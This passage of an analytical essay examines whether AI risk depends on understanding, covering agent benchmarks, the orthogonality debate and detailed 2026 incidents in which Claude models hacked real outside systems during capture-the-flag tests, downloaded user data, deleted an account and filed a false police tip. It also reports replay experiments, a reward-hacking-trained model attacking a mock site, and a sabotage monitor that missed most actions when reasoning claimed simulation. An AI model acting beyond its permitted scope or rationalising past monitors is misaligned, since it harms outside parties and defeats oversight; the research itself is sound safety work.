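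Work inside companies is also harder for AI agents than tests are. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

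Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the well-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compared extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's own data on the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the length for real work doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on the tests, it would grow 33-fold in about 18 months, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure has grown much more slowly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal steps on METR's scale are not equally hard. For AI systems, tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as difficult as tasks that take thirty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

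A defender of Brooks's view can fairly point to AI's weakness at tasks that need judgement, since judgement is close to what most people mean by understanding. This weakness matters most for the threats that need comprehension. A system that can't tell which results in a research project are important would probably also misjudge what an auditor will infer from a log. But training may explain much of the weakness, because reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check the choice of a research direction. The weakness also gives no protection against flattering chatbots or angry videos, which require little judgement. And it is shrinking, so anyone who relies on it for safety has to keep measuring it.

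### Is a machine that doesn't care closer to a tool?

Other writers think that a lack of understanding changes the risk even when ability stays the same. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophical talk, develops a late suggestion of Dennett's that a mind that really cares about anything must be made of parts that also care about things. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is very good at winning but doesn't seem to care whether it wins, and language models may be similar. The abstract quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish, who calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot and want nothing. It suggests that a system that is indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, while one with something at stake is more likely to fight.

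Animals plausibly struggle because they have something to lose. The Monte Carlo system that interferes with its switch has no parts that care, but it is still harder to switch off than a system that never learned to interfere. If a machine is indifferent in the sense that it steers towards no outcome at all, it would be closer to a tool. If it steers towards an outcome without caring, its indifference doesn't make it easier to switch off.

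The abstract also argues that a system with one simple goal is easier to fool. A corporation that seeks only profit might be satisfied with false numbers in a spreadsheet, whereas someone trying to trick a volunteer club would have to fool every member. A machine with one simple goal might therefore settle for a false score instead of changing the world, though it would still have a reason to keep people from interfering with that score.

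### Or is it harder to control?

Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, draws the opposite conclusion from another idea of Dennett's, *competence without comprehension*. A pocket calculator is competent at arithmetic but comprehends none of it. Iashvili holds that present AI systems also lack comprehension, and that they are very hard to align because they don't understand what alignment means. Developers can only add rules and filters from outside, and these fail in cases that nobody foresaw. For example, a system might refuse to tell a man how to break into a car, although the car is his and his dog is overheating inside. People can also trick such a system into ignoring its rules, because it doesn't know what the rules are for.

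Iashvili would prefer a machine that could doubt itself, like Hamlet. It would have to argue with itself before doing anything terrible, and people might use that time to talk it out of acting or shut it down. He admits that a machine with understanding could still misbehave, since people do.

Iashvili is probably right about the first threat model. A machine that understood why people wanted a boat race and acted on that understanding would not go round in circles. But scheming also requires comprehension, so adding it reduces one danger and makes another possible. The hesitation Iashvili hopes for also requires more than comprehension. Hamlet hesitates because he cares whether he is doing the right thing.

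### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis also implies that a machine that understood morality might not come to care about it.

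The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a richer kind of intelligence, one that includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. In their view, such a machine should notice that making paperclips isn't a goal worth pursuing. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other, and cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

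In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers that these arguments confuse an ability with a motive. A superintelligent machine might give the best answers to moral questions without being moved by them. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no reason to, since a machine that wants to make paperclips would make fewer if it stopped wanting to. Although people do revise their goals, Dung replies that they don't revise basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that a machine's final goal may be more like a drive. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this reply, although they still feel hungry. Bales and colleagues add that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without first examining themselves.

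Häggström, who argued against Searle that AI can be dangerous, has also raised an objection to the orthogonality thesis. Suppose that there are objective moral truths and that a superintelligent machine could know them. Suppose also that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view philosophers call *moral internalism*. Then the machine would be motivated to do what is right. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

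Dung replies that internalism is only a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Dung calls this "not comforting". Similarly, Searle's refusal to call a machine's states desires doesn't change what the machine will do.

Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, because developers can train a system to excel at almost any score they choose, including a pointless one. He leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could handle a wide range of real tasks. Perhaps only certain rewards can teach that much. AI Frontiers doubts the thesis for a different reason, because language models first learn by imitating people and seem to pick up roughly human goals along with human abilities.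 But it warns that later training on problems with checkable answers resembles the training of game-playing programs, and may make the models' goals less like ours.

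## Do recorded AI incidents need understanding to explain them?

In 2026 several AI systems broke into real organisations' computers during tests run by their developers. The harm was much smaller than anything in the threat models, but the developers had full records of what the systems wrote and did. Researchers can return to any moment in such a record, change the system's input, and see whether it still does the same thing. This lets them test explanations of the incidents, which they can't do with a thought experiment such as the paperclip maximiser.

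### Four break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a secret piece of text, the flag. According to Anthropic's first account, from July, the outside firm Irregular ran the test environment.

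According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours and lacked the safeguards that normally stop Claude from helping with hacking.

Claude Mythos 5 was given the task of breaking into a fictional company. Its plan was to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers get their software, and wait for one of the company's fictional employees to install it, but it uploaded the software to the real PyPI. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all run by security firms that check new uploads, and the model used one of them to get into a firm's database. PyPI removed the software within an hour.

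Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. It wrote that a check on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that an upload to the real PyPI would not be okay, but then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When the security firms' machines installed its software, it described them as scripted characters in the exercise.

The machine that an unreleased research model was targeting shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, reached the internet and tested whether the internet was real. Genuine security certificates suggested that it was, but some replies came back implausibly fast, and the model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. It mistook nearby machines, which belonged to strangers, for other competitors' targets and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised the name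 of a real company.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag in its proper target, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it in four runs. In the worst run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It wrote that the website was real but assumed the exercise included it.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times later. Meanwhile, it got into a stranger's machine and read somebody's personal information. It never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machine as part of the exercise, and raised the possibility that the machine was unrelated to it in only about 1 per cent of its written reasoning.

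In July Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In the words of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." By September Anthropic had dropped that explanation and said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now found *biased reasoning*, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and *recklessness*, meaning that they were willing to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

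The main evidence of bias comes from comparing how the model judged the same outputs in and out of context. Researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from other systems during the incident and showed them one at a time to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1 per cent of the time. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real. In the research model's testing period, 66 per cent of outputs were judged real out of context and 31 per cent in context.

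Mythos 5 has also exceeded its limits when its internet access was not the result of a set-up mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had switched on internet access deliberately, and that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

### A false tip to the police

In the other case, which involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned on 18 July 2026 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model used the site's form to say it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic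 told them in October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, all of which it rates as much less severe than the break-ins. Anthropic calls most of this conduct "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't obviously fit that description, since Fortune's account doesn't suggest that Haiku faced any restriction.

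### Three explanations

Each case can be explained in three ways. The model may have kept following a trained habit outside its proper setting, as the CoinRun system did when it ran past the coin. It may have pursued a goal beyond the limits people would have set. Or it may have understood its situation and disregarded what it understood.

| Case | Trained habit | Goal pursued too far | Correct grasp, disregarded |
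|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Calling odd surroundings simulated and carrying on | Getting the flag by any open route | It recognised the real internet |
| Research model | Treating any machine within reach as a target | Getting the flag after its target had gone | It recognised that the machines were strangers' |
| Opus 4.7 | Treating a matching name as a match | Finding the flag somewhere else | It recognised that it had no permission |
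| Early Opus 4.6 | Working until the session ends | Getting the flag after losing its target | It recognised that the machine was unrelated |
| Haiku 4.5 | Filling in forms and submitting them | Completing the task it had made up | It recognised that the police might read the tip |

These explanations predict different results when researchers vary the cues or the instructions. If the action is a habit, it depends on cues, so a rule against it should work best while the rule is prominent, and better evidence about the world should matter little unless training has linked that kind of evidence to stopping. If the model has a goal, it should look for another way to the flag when researchers block one, and its conduct should change when they change what counts as success. If the model understands the truth but disregards it, further evidence should change what it writes more than what it does,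 and it should admit the truth more readily when it loses nothing by doing so.

If a model disregards what it understands, that understanding can't be the whole explanation, because something else must make the model carry on. So we need to ask whether a habit or a goal would be enough to make it carry on without understanding.

### What happened when researchers changed the record

Anthropic tested the explanations by cutting a record off at some point, editing it, and letting the model continue from there many times.

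For Mythos 5, the researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate information. When the model was about to commit to the upload, these signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went on acting outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the signs. This counts heavily against an honest mistake, since someone honestly mistaken should act differently once they see that they may be wrong. The result would be expected if the model grasped that the target might be real and disregarded this, but also if it was following a habit or goal that is insensitive to whether the target is real.

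Telling the model outright that the machine was live on the public internet had a much larger effect. The model never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to put the software. This looks like a goal pursued within a limit, and it also counts against the strongest version of the third explanation, because a model that already knew the truth and didn't care would have learned nothing from the statement.

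When the record ended with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays. It stopped in 55 per cent when one step of its own activity followed the reminder, in 40 per cent when three steps did, and never when there was no reminder. Neither a goal of following the rule nor a firm grasp of it would lapse after three steps. Anthropic calls this decline a "momentum effect", and it is most consistent with a habit.

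Still, some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 understood more than it wrote. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88 per cent of its answers. The share later fell to about 15 per cent, although the evidence had only got stronger. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when researchers promised that no operator would read the reply, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

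The research model was more sensitive to whether its target was real. In replays from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of making it back off, it would have a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200 actions, but if the stretches are not independent, it might continue indefinitely. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always did when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the setting was real.

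They also changed this model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it then gave up every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone. So it did not pursue the flag in all circumstances. The early Opus 4.6 is similar evidence, since it tried eight times to stop. Both cases suggest that the models kept working because they had no accepted way to end the task, which is roughly what one would expect if training had seldom rewarded giving up.

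Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed its behaviour. It acted against the company in about 69 per cent of replays without the record and 67 per cent with it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, nearly all of which involved only reading, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had grasped that the company was real but questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always acknowledged that nobody had, so it seems to have been able to work this out but rarely raised the question itself.

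It would be easy to design a test for Haiku's tip. If the model has a habit of submitting forms, it should submit a murder tip as readily as a request for a library card, perhaps even when told to stop at the last button. If its goal is to complete the example task, telling it that the task is to fill in the form without sending it should be enough to prevent submission. If it understood what a tip was for, it should be able to say before submitting it that detectives might waste time on it. According to a summary on the Korean site PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures it disclosed in October, which fits either a habit or a goal. Until somebody runs the test, a habit is the simplest explanation. On the functional account of deception, the tip was probably false rather than deceptive, since there is no sign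 that such tips had persisted by misleading anyone.

### What training had rewarded

If a habit explains part of this, the training record might show where it came from. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, as they in fact were. In one case it used a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". These episodes occurred mainly in certain tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, and some of these tasks had flaws that ruled out the intended solution.

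But the rate of such excuses fell as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have strengthened them in any simple way, and Anthropic found no single root cause. There is better evidence about the effect of leaving some tasks out of training. Anthropic had built impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure, but it left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with more tasks of this kind scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

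Another experiment suggests a larger role for habit. Researchers built a simplified imitation of an attack that an OpenAI system had carried out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of Anthropic's eight ordinary models attacked the imitation site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to be willing to reward-hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. So a habit of getting round the rules of a task can apparently spread to behaviour that training never rewarded.

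In all four break-ins, the models were trying throughout to solve the exercise they had been given, not pursuing a goal of their own. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. It uses the term "agentic misalignment" for different cases, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model.

### Can the finding be stated without content?

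Saying that a model discounted evidence implies that its states have content, because evidence is evidence *that* something is so, and discounting it means giving it less weight than it deserves. Anyone who agrees with Searle that nothing in a program means anything will need to describe the finding differently.

We can try to describe an incident without referring to understanding. When a copy of Mythos 5 was shown one of the outputs alone and asked where it came from, it usually wrote that the system was real. When the same output came at the end of a long record of hacking, the model usually wrote that the system was simulated. Adding certificates made it write "real" more often but did not change how often it acted. This description mentions only inputs, words and actions, and it keeps all the numbers. It also allows for a mistake, because the written sentence "this is a simulation" was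 false, whatever was going on inside the model.

However, the description doesn't explain why the inputs belong together. A certificate, a company's name and a statement about a machine have almost nothing in common as strings of characters, but each is a sign that a system is real. The researchers chose their edits on that basis, and the models' words mostly shifted in the direction the researchers expected. The simplest explanation is that some state inside the model tracks whether a system is real, and that this state affected what the model wrote more than what it did. Such a state has content by the same undemanding standard under which a frog's signal has content.

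The bias does not require comprehension. It looks more like a lapse of comprehension, because the model wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong and had evidence that this was the real PyPI, but failed to connect the two. The rest of its conduct is harder to explain without comprehension. It worked for hours on websites it had not been prepared for, and combined a fact about an imaginary employee with facts about how a public site works. A fixed habit could not easily do that, so the model probably had a fairly flexible understanding of software but a poor understanding of its own situation.

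### Looking for goals and beliefs inside

To check directly what a model represents, Anthropic used a tool that turns the model's activations into a paragraph of ordinary English. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of those the tool's paragraph indicated that the surroundings were real. A second tool showed that activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6 per cent of positions, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text). Both results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down, because the first tool can make things up and the second gives only single words. The first tool's paragraphs also described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but they may only have been describing the text, since the model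 was writing an argument for going on.

Project Telos, which Mario Giulianelli of University College London leads, is trying to develop a general method for detecting goals. It starts from attribution by best explanation, but doesn't assume that the system acts perfectly rationally. Its researchers put a language model in a simple world, a grid of squares, tell it to reach a certain square, and make the tests harder in four stages:

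1. They compare the model's moves with the best possible moves.
2. They rotate or reflect the grid, which leaves the problem equally hard. A model that still heads for the old position was not aiming at the goal square.
3. They disturb the model's progress by adding walls, moving the goal or moving the model.
4. They add other goals, such as fetching a key first, or limits, such as a maximum number of steps.

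They also plan to use probes to see whether the model's activations record how far away the goal is. If the recorded distance changes when the goal moves, the model probably uses it to choose its moves. A model that fails to reach the goal might turn out to have an accurate record of its distance from some other square, in which case it was competently pursuing the wrong square.

The early results come from the easiest stages, and even there the language model gpt-oss-20B made basic errors. On nine-by-nine grids, it sometimes chose a perfect route. But on one grid, its chosen moves from two neighbouring squares led to each other, so it would have gone back and forth forever, and on another it chose to walk into walls. The researchers do not yet know how close to perfect a model's choices must be before it counts as having the goal. Errors like these may also show a lack of ability rather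 than the lack of a goal. This would be much harder to settle in a hacking exercise, where nobody can list the best moves.

Anthropic's replays are a rough version of the third and fourth stages. They suggest that the models had a goal, since the models looked for new routes when an old one closed, but that the goal was closer to "finish the exercise in some acceptable way" than to "get the flag".

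### METR's judgement of the present risk

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which a scheming model would need.

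Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing.

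This argument for safety relies on the models' limited capabilities, so it holds only as long as those limits do. It also doesn't show whether the models have goals or understand their situation. If METR is right, a model with the same faults as Mythos 5 but much greater ability would be much more dangerous, whichever explanation of those faults is correct.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The record of Mythos 5's break-in gives some reason for that doubt. When Anthropic ran it through a monitor that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning indicated that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed and only the actions and their results left, it flagged about half.
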